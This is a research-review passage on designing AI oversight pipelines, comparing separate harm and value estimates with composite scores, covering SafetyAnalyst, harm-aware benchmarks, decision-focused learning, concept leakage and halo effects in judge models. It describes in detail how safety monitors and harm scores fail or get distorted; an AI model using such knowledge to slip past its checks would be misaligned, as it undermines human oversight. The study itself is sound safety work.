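In all of these methods, the harm estimate is still a single number from a network. SafetyAnalyst, the moderation system with 28 published weights, breaks that number down as well. Its models list everyone an answer might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit each of these stakeholders, and the possible effects of each action. They grade each effect's likelihood on three levels and its extent on four. Li and colleagues call the result a harm-benefit tree. For a question about what instigated the Rwandan genocide, the tree includes a low chance of minor distress to the user and a high chance that the user gains accurate information.

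Each harmful effect then adds this product to the total:

weight of the action's category × weight of the likelihood × weight of the extent × weight for immediacy

Benefits are discounted and subtracted from the score. Sixteen of the 28 weights are for categories of harmful action, such as self-harm or privacy. Five set the relative importance of the levels of likelihood and extent for harms, and five do the same for benefits. The last two are the discounts for delayed effects and for benefits.

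Under the fitted weights, benefits count for only 7.59 percent as much as harms, and defamation counts for more than any other category, including harm to children. A regulator who disagrees can change these weights directly or refit them to labels from the people the system serves. For example, a service for children could give more weight to violent or sexual content.

Li and colleagues suspect that the 7.59 percent reflects the labels they fitted the weights to, and that those labels may have undervalued the benefits of being helpful. A classifier trained on the same labels could easily absorb the same bias, but it would have no weight that showed the bias to a reader.

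SafetyAnalyst is also accurate. Li and colleagues measured F1, which is high only if a system catches most harmful requests and raises few false alarms. Across six sets of test prompts, SafetyAnalyst averaged 0.81. The next-best moderation system, WildGuard, averaged just under 0.72, although GPT-4 scored 0.82 when asked directly whether a request was harmful. WildGuard did better on four of the six sets, and SafetyAnalyst's lead over it comes mainly from the largest, SORRY-Bench, which supplied 55 percent of the prompts. The comparison is good evidence that a system whose reasoning can be inspected can compete with opaque classifiers, but weaker evidence that separating harms from benefits improves accuracy, because the systems differ in many other ways.

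The main drawback is speed. On the same hardware, SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per request and WildGuard took 0.22. At those speeds, reviewing the 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex would take 73 minutes instead of less than 3. Running the harm and benefit models in parallel would halve SafetyAnalyst's time. Li and colleagues also suggest leaving out the less useful parts of the tree. Removing benefits reduced accuracy less than removing harms did, but they warn that this may not hold on other data.

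### Keeping harm out of the average

Some recent evaluations produce an overall score but deliberately leave harm out of it. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 400 requests for help from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice. In one request, an undocumented Afghan girl whom a trafficker forces to beg in Tehran asks how to send money to her family. GPT-5.5 advised her to call emergency numbers or tell the transit police, although the police are more likely to detain an undocumented child than to protect her.

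A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it understood the situation, whether the person could act on it, its tone and its honesty. The overall score is

(3 × comprehension + 3 × feasibility + tone + honesty) / 8

The judge also rated how safe the advice was, once for physical harm and once for social harm such as punishment by family or employers. Iranmanesh and colleagues report these ratings separately because averaging them with the other ratings would let fluency make up for dangerous advice.

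Their results show how much averaging safety into the overall score could have hidden. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 4.39 overall and Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.60, but their safety ratings were almost the same, at 3.08 and 3.06. On social harm alone, Kimi-K2.6 was clearly safer (3.07 against 2.68). If the formula had given safety the same weight as comprehension, GPT-6.1-Sol would still have scored 4.03, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasibility but 0.09 lower on safety.

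Separate ratings also help identify answers that are safe but not useful. The four weakest models did better on safety than on feasibility, apparently because their answers were often so thin that they recommended nothing dangerous. Someone who looked only at harm could mistake those answers for good advice.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, go further and use the harm scores as a veto. Five judge models rate an answer to a medical question on seven kinds of harm, from 0 to 1, and the system takes the median rating for each kind. If any median reaches 0.4, the answer counts as critical. The system also reports a weighted average of the seven, but the verdict doesn't depend on it. For example, an answer that scores 0.8 for informational harm, such as a false clinical claim, and zero for everything else is critical, even though its weighted average is only 0.2 because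 informational harm has a weight of 0.25. In their test of one model, 13.4 percent of the answers to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, were critical, compared with 2.9 percent for PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 medical cases, most of them real hospital admissions, to AI systems. At each stage, a system saw only the evidence available at that point and chose tests, treatments and next steps. Raters scored every decision for clinical validity and, separately, for potential harm. The two scores can differ, since an unnecessary test may be harmless and a defensible treatment may still carry some risk.

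At the teaching hospital that supplied a third of the cases, 55.2 percent of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. Only 24.8 percent included a clinically unacceptable decision, so an audit that checked only clinical acceptability would have missed many of the potentially harmful runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis 91.6 percent of the time, but 35.2 percent of those successes included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent.

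Separate ratings also changed the assessment of how well human correction works. When a system made its first serious error, telling it to reconsider fixed the error in 24.8 percent of cases, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed it in 73.6 percent. But within two stages, the system made a new, unrelated and potentially harmful decision in 30.2 percent of the cases with an explanation, compared with 19.7 percent of those without one. An evaluation that recorded only whether the original error was fixed would have missed this difference.

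Chen and colleagues also checked the harm ratings. A judge model rated every decision, and people with clinical backgrounds re-rated a sample, with senior physicians settling the widest disagreements. The judge flagged 50.0 percent of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the clinicians flagged 23.5 percent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the judge and the clinicians was 0.54 for the final diagnosis but only 0.21 for harm. Because the audit kept harm separate, the researchers could see that the judge was least reliable on harm and base their headline results on the clinicians' ratings instead. Agreement on harm was also low among the clinicians, at 0.16 in a pilot where ten of them rated the same 50 errors.

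### The objection that visible weights mislead

Figures such as 7.59 percent look more exact than the judgments behind them. People may mistake a published weight for a measurement when somebody chose it, and a step-by-step calculation may discourage them from questioning its result. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa based their seven weights on the literature and expert judgment, and recommend a formal study with clinicians and ethicists before anyone relies on the weights in practice. De Fine Licht and Folland suggest that public agencies multiply harms by 1.5. They reached the principle behind this number by adjusting the weight until it gave consistent results on established philosophical examples. They also warn of automation bias, in which caseworkers accept a system's output despite evidence against it.

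But a hidden weight is no better justified than a visible one, and a visible one can be tested. At a λ of 1.5, action A scores −4 and is blocked, while action B scores +3.5 and is allowed. An official who isn't sure about 1.5 can try other values and find that the decision on A changes at 1.25, while the decision on B stays the same up to 5. Reasonable disagreement about the weight could therefore change the decision on A but not the one on B, so the pipeline could send actions like A to a human. De Fine Licht and Folland recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, along with pilot studies in real agencies.

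Testing the weight doesn't help when people dispute whether a single scale makes sense. Li and colleagues concede that adding up harms and benefits will not be enough for safe decisions, partly because some values may not be comparable. For conflicts between basic values such as privacy and welfare, de Fine Licht and Folland propose ruling out the options that are clearly worse and leaving the rest to public deliberation, with published reasons and a right of appeal. Separate estimates make an appeal easier because people can challenge a specific figure. De Fine Licht and Folland contrast their approach with SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud detection system that relied on secret indicators and models. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life.

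The reply is less convincing when the harm ratings are wrong. If Chen and colleagues had put their judge's ratings into a published formula with carefully chosen weights, anyone could have inspected every step, but the rate of unsafe decisions would still have been about twice the clinicians' rate. Only the comparison with the clinicians revealed the error, so visible weights deserve confidence only if someone also checks H against outcomes or expert judgment.

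## When one score decides better, and when separate estimates do

A harm estimate that an auditor can check may still lead to worse decisions than a model trained on the decisions themselves. Operations researchers have studied a very similar problem with proofs, simulations and a field trial. Their results favour separate estimates when the model that produces them has roughly the right form, and training for the decision when it doesn't.

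### Fitting one model in two ways

Suppose a company sets aside staff time each day to repair damage done by its agents. Each unused hour costs 1, and each hour of repairs that has to wait costs 99. The cheapest reserve then covers all repairs on 99 percent of days. The company has records for 1,000 days and assumes that daily repair hours follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and an unknown mean (the numbers are again invented).

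Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare ways of making such a decision from data. They measure each by its *regret*, which is how much more a decision costs on average than the best possible one:

R(w) = v₀(w) − v₀(w*)

where v₀(w) is the true average cost of decision w, and w* is the best decision.

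In *estimate-then-optimize*, developers find the parameters θ that best explain the past observations z₁ to zₙ. They then choose w_θ, the decision that would be cheapest if the model with those parameters were true:

θ maximises Σ log p_θ(zᵢ)

In *integrated estimation-optimization*, they choose the parameters whose decision would have been cheapest on the past data:

θ minimises (1/n) Σ c(w_θ, zᵢ)

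Here p_θ(z) is the probability (or density) the model assigns to observation z, and c(w, z) is the cost of decision w when z happens. Estimate-then-optimize is another name for two-stage learning. A pipeline that estimates V and H and then applies a combination rule is an example. Integrated estimation-optimization is a form of decision-focused learning.

With the two-stage method, the company averages its 1,000 days to get about 40 hours, then adds the 23.3 hours that a normal distribution requires for 99 percent coverage. With the integrated method, it finds the reserve that would have been cheapest over those days, which is roughly the one that covered 99 percent of them. It then works back to the mean that implies this reserve.

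### When the model has the right form

If repair hours really are normally distributed, the best reserve is 63.3 hours and both methods get close to it. The two-stage method does better because it uses all 1,000 days to estimate the mean, while the integrated reserve depends mainly on the ten or so worst days. The average regret is about 0.01 for the two-stage method and 0.19 for the integrated one, or 14 times as much. The chance of a regret above 0.1 is about 0.6 percent with the two-stage method and 46 percent with the integrated one.

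Elmachtoub and colleagues proved in 2023 that this ordering holds generally when the model is well specified and there is enough data. They showed *stochastic dominance*, meaning that for any threshold, the two-stage method is no more likely than the integrated one to have a regret above it. This holds because regret near the best decision grows with the square of the error in θ, and in large samples no standard estimator of θ has a lower variance than the one the two-stage method uses. The result also covers decisions that depend on observed features of each case, as oversight decisions do.

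However, the theorem covers smooth, adjustable decisions, such as the size of a reserve, and an oversight pipeline can often only allow or block. Under the rule V − λH, that choice is a linear problem. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Hu, Kallus and Mao, which found that for linear problems the regret of the two-stage method can shrink much faster as data grows, again if the model is well specified. The case for separate estimates therefore extends to the simple rule, although the proof is different.

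### When the model has the wrong form

Now suppose that repairs take at least 30 hours a day and occasionally far more, with the same mean of 40 and standard deviation of 10. If the hours above 30 follow an exponential distribution, the best reserve is 76.1 hours. The two-stage method still gives 63.3, so the company runs short on 3.6 percent of days instead of 1 percent, and more data won't fix this.

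| | Normal distribution | Skewed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Best reserve, in hours | 63.3 | 76.1 |
| Average regret, two-stage | 0.01 | 13 |
| Average regret, integrated | 0.19 | 0.5 |

The 2023 paper also proves that with unlimited data, the integrated method's regret is never higher than the two-stage method's when the model is misspecified. Together, its two theorems imply that the preferred method switches as soon as the model is even slightly wrong. Since every real model is slightly wrong, the theorems are little help in choosing between the methods.

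*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) splits regret into three parts. One part remains however much data there is, and the other two shrink in proportion to 1/√n and 1/n.

The part that remains is never larger for the integrated method. The 1/√n part is zero for the integrated method, because it has found the best setting of θ, where a small change in θ barely changes the regret. The two-stage method may settle at a point where small changes do matter. In the skewed example, a typical sampling error of 0.3 hours in the mean changes the regret by about 0.8. Elmachtoub and colleagues call the integrated method's two advantages a "universal double benefit". The two-stage method can do better only on the 1/n part, and does so when the model is nearly right.

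Which method is better overall depends on δ, the difference between the regrets that remain with unlimited data. In the skewed example, δ is about 13. When δ is large compared with the sampling noise, the integrated method is better. When δ is small or zero, very large regrets are less likely with the two-stage method, up to a statistical error that shrinks with more data. For moderate regrets, neither method is better in general.

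Elmachtoub and colleagues describe the two-stage method's advantage as relatively minor and limited to restrictive conditions. The repair example is consistent with this, since using the integrated method unnecessarily loses 0.18 hours a day, while relying on the wrong distribution loses 13. But the example makes misspecification look especially bad because the company needs to know about its worst days. If it only needed the average, the two-stage answer of 40 hours would be right under both distributions.

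### Why the tail matters for oversight

Regret varies in these theorems because the training data varies. An organisation usually trains its pipeline on one dataset, then uses it on every action, so it can't average out an unlucky sample. Suppose one training method always produces a pipeline with a regret of 1 hour per action. Another produces a perfect pipeline 95 percent of the time and one with a regret of 20 hours per action the other 5 percent. Their average regret is the same, but with the second method, one organisation in twenty would lose 20 hours per action. If a vendor sells the same pipeline to all its customers, an unlucky sample affects all of them. An overseer may therefore reasonably accept a slightly higher average regret to reduce the chance of a very large one.

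A lighter tail in this sense doesn't protect against a single disastrous action, though. Regret is already an average over actions, so a pipeline with low regret can still allow a catastrophe if it is rare enough or if the cost function gives it too little weight.

### Good decisions from wrong parameters

These proofs don't directly compare separate estimates with a composite score. The integrated method still has parameters that look like estimates, but it fits them to the decision, so they need not be accurate. In the skewed example, it chooses a reserve of 76.1 hours. Because the model assumes a normal distribution, the company's log would then show a mean of 76.1 − 23.3 = 52.8 hours, when the true mean is 40. An auditor who compared the log with the repair records would find a large error in the mean, even though that mean produces the better decision. This is a milder version of the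 effect Cameron and colleagues proved, in which a model sets one component to the whole product and the other to 1.

The 2023 paper also covers sample average approximation, a method with no model that picks the decision with the lowest average loss on past data. It does no better than the integrated method when the other methods' model is well specified, and has the lowest regret when it isn't. A composite score trained on observed losses would resemble this method. The theorems don't support using one trained on verdicts, because its training data doesn't include losses.

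### A field trial in India

The main field evidence comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can phone only some of them. In *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of choosing whom to call.

The researchers split 9,000 mothers into three equal groups. One group received no calls from health workers. In each of the other two, a model chose 300 mothers to call each week for six weeks. The model predicted each mother's chance of listening the following week, given whether she was listening now and whether she got a call. A formula turned these probabilities into a priority score. For the two-stage group, the researchers had trained the model to predict the probabilities accurately. For the decision-focused group,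 they had trained the same kind of network to maximise the listening expected from the resulting call schedule.

The researchers added up the weekly drops in the number of mothers listening. By the end of the study, the total for the group without calls was 1,765. Decision-focused calls prevented 560 of these drops, or about 31 percent (p = 0.024), and two-stage calls prevented 181, or 10 percent (p = 0.48).

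The decision-focused model chose mothers better, even though its probabilities were less accurate. Its average error was 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the two-stage model. But among the mothers who would benefit most from a call, its error was slightly smaller (0.35 against 0.37), and 41 percent of the mothers at the top of its list belonged there, compared with 22 percent for the two-stage model. An auditor who checked only the probabilities across all mothers would have picked the two-stage model, even though it chose worse. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that ARMMAN's staff checked the decision-focused method for bias by looking at which mothers it selected.

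The trial is weaker evidence for decision-focused learning than the two percentages suggest. Both p-values compare one method's group with the mothers who received no calls. A rough calculation from the reported coefficients gives a p-value of about 0.12 for the difference between the two methods. A footnote to the significance tests refers readers to an erratum. After a call, listening increased by 17 seconds per message for mothers in the decision-focused group and 7 seconds for those in the two-stage group, which was a significant difference. But the methods chose different mothers, so some of that gap may reflect who got the calls.

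*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of five years of the project, gives another reason for caution. In an earlier trial with 23,003 mothers, two-stage calls reduced the drops by 32 percent compared with no calls, about as much as decision-focused calls did later. The two-stage method's result therefore varied between trials by as much as the gap between the methods.

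The review also describes a larger study of 34,453 mothers, in which more of those who received decision-focused calls reported taking calcium after the birth (a score of 0.306 against 0.244, p = 0.041). That study had no two-stage group, so it supports the calls but doesn't replicate the comparison. The review concludes that developers should put decision quality ahead of predictive accuracy. Because there has been only one direct comparison in the field, that conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis for oversight pipelines but not an established result.

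Simulations of 100 mothers in the 2023 paper suggest that decision-focused learning has the largest advantage when there is little data on each mother, and that the advantage shrinks as data grows. The method also did up to 6 percent worse when the number of calls differed between training and use. Changing λ in an oversight pipeline could similarly reduce performance, because a model fitted to decisions under one weight may not suit another.

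### When weak attribute scores hurt

Reward models provide a test closer to AI oversight. In one experiment, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* compares a single-score model trained on Skywork80K, a preference dataset, with an attribute model trained on the part of HelpSteer2 that overlaps with Skywork80K. Both models started from Gemma 2B, a small language model, and were tested on prompts from a different source. A larger reward model fine-tuned on human preferences judged the results.

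When the researchers used the average of the two separately trained models to train a chatbot, the judge's scores rose steadily. But when they used it to pick the best of up to 405 answers, it did worse than the single score alone, which they blame on the weak attribute model. A pipeline that screens finished answers is more like this second use, so adding poor component scores to a good overall score could make its decisions worse.

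How weak the attribute scores were depended heavily on the underlying model. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench for Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. The smaller dataset combines 40,000 preferences with HelpSteer2's human ratings, and the larger combines 400,000 preferences with 240,000 machine-rated answers.

| Model and dataset | Single score, trained alone | Attributes, trained alone | Single score, trained jointly | Attributes, trained jointly |
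|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, larger | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |

Gemma's single score did much better than its separately trained attributes. With Mistral 7B, this gap shrank to 2.5 points on the smaller dataset and disappeared on the larger one. After joint training, Mistral's attribute average was slightly better than its single score on both datasets. The disadvantage of separate scores in the Gemma results therefore seems to come partly from using a very small model.

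Joint training also reduced the need for ratings. An 8-billion-parameter model with learned attribute weights scored 90.4 after training on 20,000 attribute ratings. ArmoRM, a model of the same size, needed 585,400 ratings to get the same score. But joint training didn't always help. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the attribute average of Mistral 7B fell from 65.1 to 61.0 on the larger dataset.

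The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, a high single score from a jointly trained model guarantees a minimum for the *average* of the attribute scores. This is a weak guarantee for oversight, because an answer could meet the minimum with high scores for correctness and clarity and still do badly on harm. The experiments don't resolve this either, since RewardBench measures agreement with preferred answers, not the consequences of wrong decisions.

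### Predicting which design will decide better

The amount of data on each component matters more than the total. A thousand actions like action A give enough incidents to estimate the average outage rate to within about 22 percent, but a thousand like action B give far too few. If developers have plenty of verdicts and almost no incidents, a composite score will probably agree with reviewers more often than a rule based on a poor harm estimate. Joint training is worth trying before giving up the harm estimate, since it helped most where the attribute scores were weak.

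Scarce data doesn't clearly favour decision-focused learning, however. The method did best with little data in the Indian simulations, but *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025) warns that it increases the risk of overfitting to the data used for the decisions, especially if those data are noisy. One compromise is to train partly for accurate prediction. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), for example, uses the ordinary prediction error to guide training on decisions.

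How well separate estimates work also depends on the rule that combines them. Accurate averages are enough for a linear rule such as V − λH, as *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) also notes, but they are not always enough for a rule that multiplies probability by severity. A rule about the worst 1 percent of outcomes requires the shape of the distribution, and the two-stage method failed on this in the repair example. Separate estimates are therefore safest when the rule is linear and the harm model is trained directly on expected harm.

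The model may still fit poorly, which developers can test by fitting it both ways. If it has the right form and there is enough data, the two methods should give nearly the same parameters. In the repair example, both would give a mean of about 40 hours under the normal distribution, but under the skewed one they would give 40 and 52.8. A gap that large means the company should change the model before trusting its two-stage decisions. If a better model brings the two results close together, the company can keep an estimate that an auditor can check and lose little in decision quality.

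## Whether a separate harm estimate measures harm alone

An auditor who checks H assumes that it measures only expected harm. That assumption can be wrong because of how developers train the model, how a judge model grades, or what the harm labels recorded.

### How the decision leaks into the harm figure

Researchers have studied the training problem mostly in *concept bottleneck models*, neural networks that first predict a set of named concepts, then make a decision from those predictions alone. A network that identifies birds might predict wing colour and beak shape, then use those predictions to choose a species. A pipeline that estimates V and H and then applies a combination rule has much the same structure.

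The weakness of these models is *leakage*, which is information in a concept's score that doesn't belong to the concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. Training can therefore encode signs of spread in the grade score. This improves the recommendations, but a doctor who corrects the grade may also change the information about spread.

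The same could happen to a harm estimate. Suppose reviewers allow action A, the database restructuring, if the user asked for it and block it otherwise. Its expected harm is 16 hours either way, and neither V nor H is supposed to reflect whether the user asked. A network trained on the reviewers' verdicts can still learn to output an H of 10 when the user asked and 22 when the user didn't. With V at 20 and λ at 1, the scores are +10 and −2, so both decisions match the reviewers' even though both harm estimates are wrong.

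Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a simple measure:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c)

Here y is the decision, c is the true concept values and ĉ is the predicted ones. The formula measures how much ĉ reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows c. To estimate it, an auditor trains one classifier to predict the decision from c and another to predict it from both c and ĉ, then compares their average log loss.

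If half of the users in the example asked for action A, someone who knows only the true value and harm can predict the verdict no better than a coin toss, so their uncertainty is 1 bit. The logged H removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no decision. Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, where it generally fell as they reduced the leakage. It was sometimes negative, which true leakage can't be. To use the measure in practice, an auditor would also need a trusted figure for the true harm.

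Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for such a measure. In one of Parisini and colleagues' experiments, two models predicted the concepts with 99.3 and 99.5 percent accuracy and the decision with 99.0 and 99.1 percent. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model did as well as a decision model trained on true concepts, but the second did 30 percentage points worse because its decisions had depended on something in the predicted scores other than the concepts.

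### When leakage arises

Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to several causes, all of which can affect a harm estimate. One is that the set of concepts omits something the decision depends on, like the user's request in the example. When the researchers removed a significant share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A score can also leak other information when it can express more than its concept needs. Yes/no concepts leaked more when the network represented them as unbounded numbers than as probabilities. An estimate of expected harm has to be graded, so developers can't round it to yes or no. They can leave less room for other information by using coarse levels, as SafetyAnalyst does for likelihood and extent.

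Leakage also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the final step was too simple to capture the true relationship. If reviewers weight large outages more than in proportion to their hours, but the pipeline applies V − λH to plain hours, training on the reviewers' verdicts would distort H to compensate for the mismatch.

The remaining cause is weak supervision of the concepts, which depends on how developers train the two stages.

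| Training | Concept model learns from | Decision model learns from | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concepts | None with yes/no concepts |
| Sequential | Concept labels | Predicted concepts | Similar to joint training |
| Joint | Concept labels and decisions | Predicted concepts | Falls with more weight on the labels, but not to zero |

Joint training minimises w × (error in the concepts) + (error in the decision), where developers choose the weight w. At w = 0, the network learns only from the decisions, as in integrated estimation. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, raising w reduced leakage, but not below a minimum that depended on the type of model. When w was above about 10, the network often learned the decision badly.

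Sequential training can leak even though the decisions never influence the concept model, because graded predictions contain extra information about the original input that the decision model learns to use. A pipeline with a fixed λ avoids this because it has no decision model to train. Developers who want to fit λ to verdicts can use experts' estimates of each action's value and harm, which corresponds to independent training.

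### The argument that some leakage is harmless

Preventing leakage can make a model much less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares two models that identify birds from photographs with only 22 labelled concepts. The independently trained model was right 47.6 percent of the time. The other, which had 500 additional unlabelled values, was right 73.3 percent of the time and predicted the concepts almost as well.

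Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the concepts leave out, and if the information about each concept stays in a separate part of the network's representation that a correction can change without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, he trains the network to make good decisions when someone replaces every predicted concept with its true value. With that training, an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for a species matched those in the independent model, compared with 2.0 without it.

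In the user-request example, a benign design would report an H of 16 in both cases and put the rest in a third number, +6 if the user asked and −6 if not. The scores would still be +10 and −2, and a regulator's limit on H would work as intended. But the third number would have no label, so an auditor couldn't say what it stood for, and a large enough third number could outweigh any harm. When developers know what is missing, it is better for them to label it. Codex's reviewer, for instance, assesses the user's authorization separately from risk.

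### Correcting one estimate and leaving the other

If an auditor or a human reviewer corrects an error in H but not in V, the decision can get worse. Suppose restructuring a database would save 20 hours and has an expected harm of 24, so the pipeline should block it. The pipeline overestimates how many services use the database, so it puts V at 28 and H at 32. The two errors cancel, and the score of −4 is right. If a reviewer corrects H to 24 and leaves V at 28, the score becomes +4 and the pipeline allows the action.

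Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, show in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that the conditions for benign leakage don't prevent this. They prove that a correction can increase the expected error by any amount, even when one condition holds exactly and the other comes arbitrarily close to holding. This happens because the decision model has learned to work with the concept model's usual mistakes, and a correction gives it a combination of inputs it has rarely or never seen.

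They then trained bird classifiers on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for every correction that made the predictions worse reduced this share to 51.4 percent, with almost no change in accuracy. The declines during correction were small on average and more common when the concepts left out more of what the task needed.

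Even that improvement may partly reflect worse initial predictions, which leave less accuracy for a correction to destroy. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) repeated the bird experiment and found that the penalty reduced the damage from corrections for all 80 sets of concepts. However, it also made the predictions worse for all 80, and almost all of that decline was present before any correction. In breast-ultrasound diagnosis, they found that training against the worst-case correction reduced the damage from corrections but reduced their benefit even more, in all 21 comparisons.

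Correcting H would look perfectly safe by this standard in a pipeline that ignored H. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the damage and benefit of corrections separately, along with the error before and after correction. An auditor who only wants to know whether H is accurate can compare it with the evidence without changing the decision. Anyone who overrides H in a live pipeline should re-estimate V at the same time.

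### One impression behind several scores

Many pipelines get their estimates from a judge model, which can mix harm with other qualities even without joint training. Psychologists call this the *halo effect* in people, where a rater's overall impression affects the score for every criterion. A judge model may rate a clear, helpful answer as less harmful than it is. This may be why GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were so closely correlated.

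A correlation alone doesn't prove halo, because good answers may really be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tried to separate halo from real quality in a pre-registered study of 12 language models, which graded 977 Brazilian school essays on five criteria. The study used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each judge's severity, then measured how strongly the leftover variation in the five scores was correlated. The correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another.

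After a further check, Sunkavalli withdrew the conclusion these figures suggest, that language models have at least as much halo as people. The models and the people had graded different essays on different criteria. When he had the models grade the same English essays as the people and analysed both groups together, the median for the models was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The human figures changed so much between the two analyses that he considers the comparison unresolved. There is therefore good evidence of halo in judge models, but not that it is worse than in people.

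Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, measure the problem differently. They take texts that people scored the same on one criterion, such as relevance, and split them into a half where people's scores on the other criteria are similar to the relevance score and a half where they are very different. A judge that looks only at relevance should agree with people equally well in both halves, but a judge swayed by the other criteria will do worse in the second half, because those criteria pull its relevance score away from the one people gave.

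Every judge model tested did significantly worse in the second half on at least some criteria. When Llama 3.3 70B judged news summaries, its correlation with human scores was 0.30 lower on average, and for GPT-5.4 Mini the gap was 0.20. Larger models agreed more with people overall but didn't consistently have smaller gaps.

### Whether separate calls help

The obvious remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge can't see its other scores. In an exploratory test on six cheaper models, Sunkavalli found that this cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and reduced the halo for five of the six. Li and Chaturvedi's results, averaged here over four kinds of text, were mixed.

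| Judge | Gap, all criteria in one call | Gap, one criterion per call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.189 | 0.183 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.205 | 0.164 |

Only Qwen3 improved much. The studies may disagree because they measure different things. Separate calls stop one score from influencing the next, so the scores are less correlated. But the judge reads the whole text each time, so a badly written summary can still lower its relevance score.

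Telling the judge to ignore the other criteria didn't reliably help either. Li and Chaturvedi had more success deleting irrelevant remarks from the judge's written reasoning and then asking for a new score, which reduced the average gap by about 0.02. The gap was much smaller with a method that splits a summary into individual facts and checks each one against the source. It was 0.05 to 0.06 (not statistically significant), compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for an ordinary judge on the same criterion. A pipeline could assess harm the same way, by checking whether a command deletes files or touches a shared server instead of rating how harmful it seems.

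Using a second model to check the first model's harm scores is of limited use because both can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges, including language models and Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, on nine sets of material that people had also judged. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. The main conclusions were the same whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or a whole rubric at once.

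### What the harm labels measured

H's training data can also distort it. *Safe RLHF*'s cost model learns partly from comparisons in which people pick the more harmful of two answers. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that when both answers are harmless, training still has to score one as more harmful. They argue that this can push a harmless answer's score above zero, into the range that means "harmful", because comparisons soon outnumber safe/unsafe labels. Five answers, for example, yield ten comparisons but only five labels.

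The second part of this argument is weaker than the first. *Safe RLHF*'s formula includes a label term for both answers in each comparison, so the comparisons don't outnumber the labels. The two goals are also compatible. For example, scores of −3 and −1 rank two harmless answers and keep both below zero. Pandit and colleagues describe a counterexample with five answers, but the formula doesn't force a harmless answer above zero if the rankings agree with the labels. The objection is stronger against a cost model trained on comparisons alone, such as the one in HC-RLHF.

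Even if every harmless answer scores below zero, the scores can differ for reasons other than harm. Annotators who have to choose between two equally harmless answers must decide on some other basis, perhaps tone or usefulness, and the cost model then learns that preference as if it were harm. The difference between a score of −3 and a score of −1 would then count toward a limit on average cost, even if the two answers were equally harmless.

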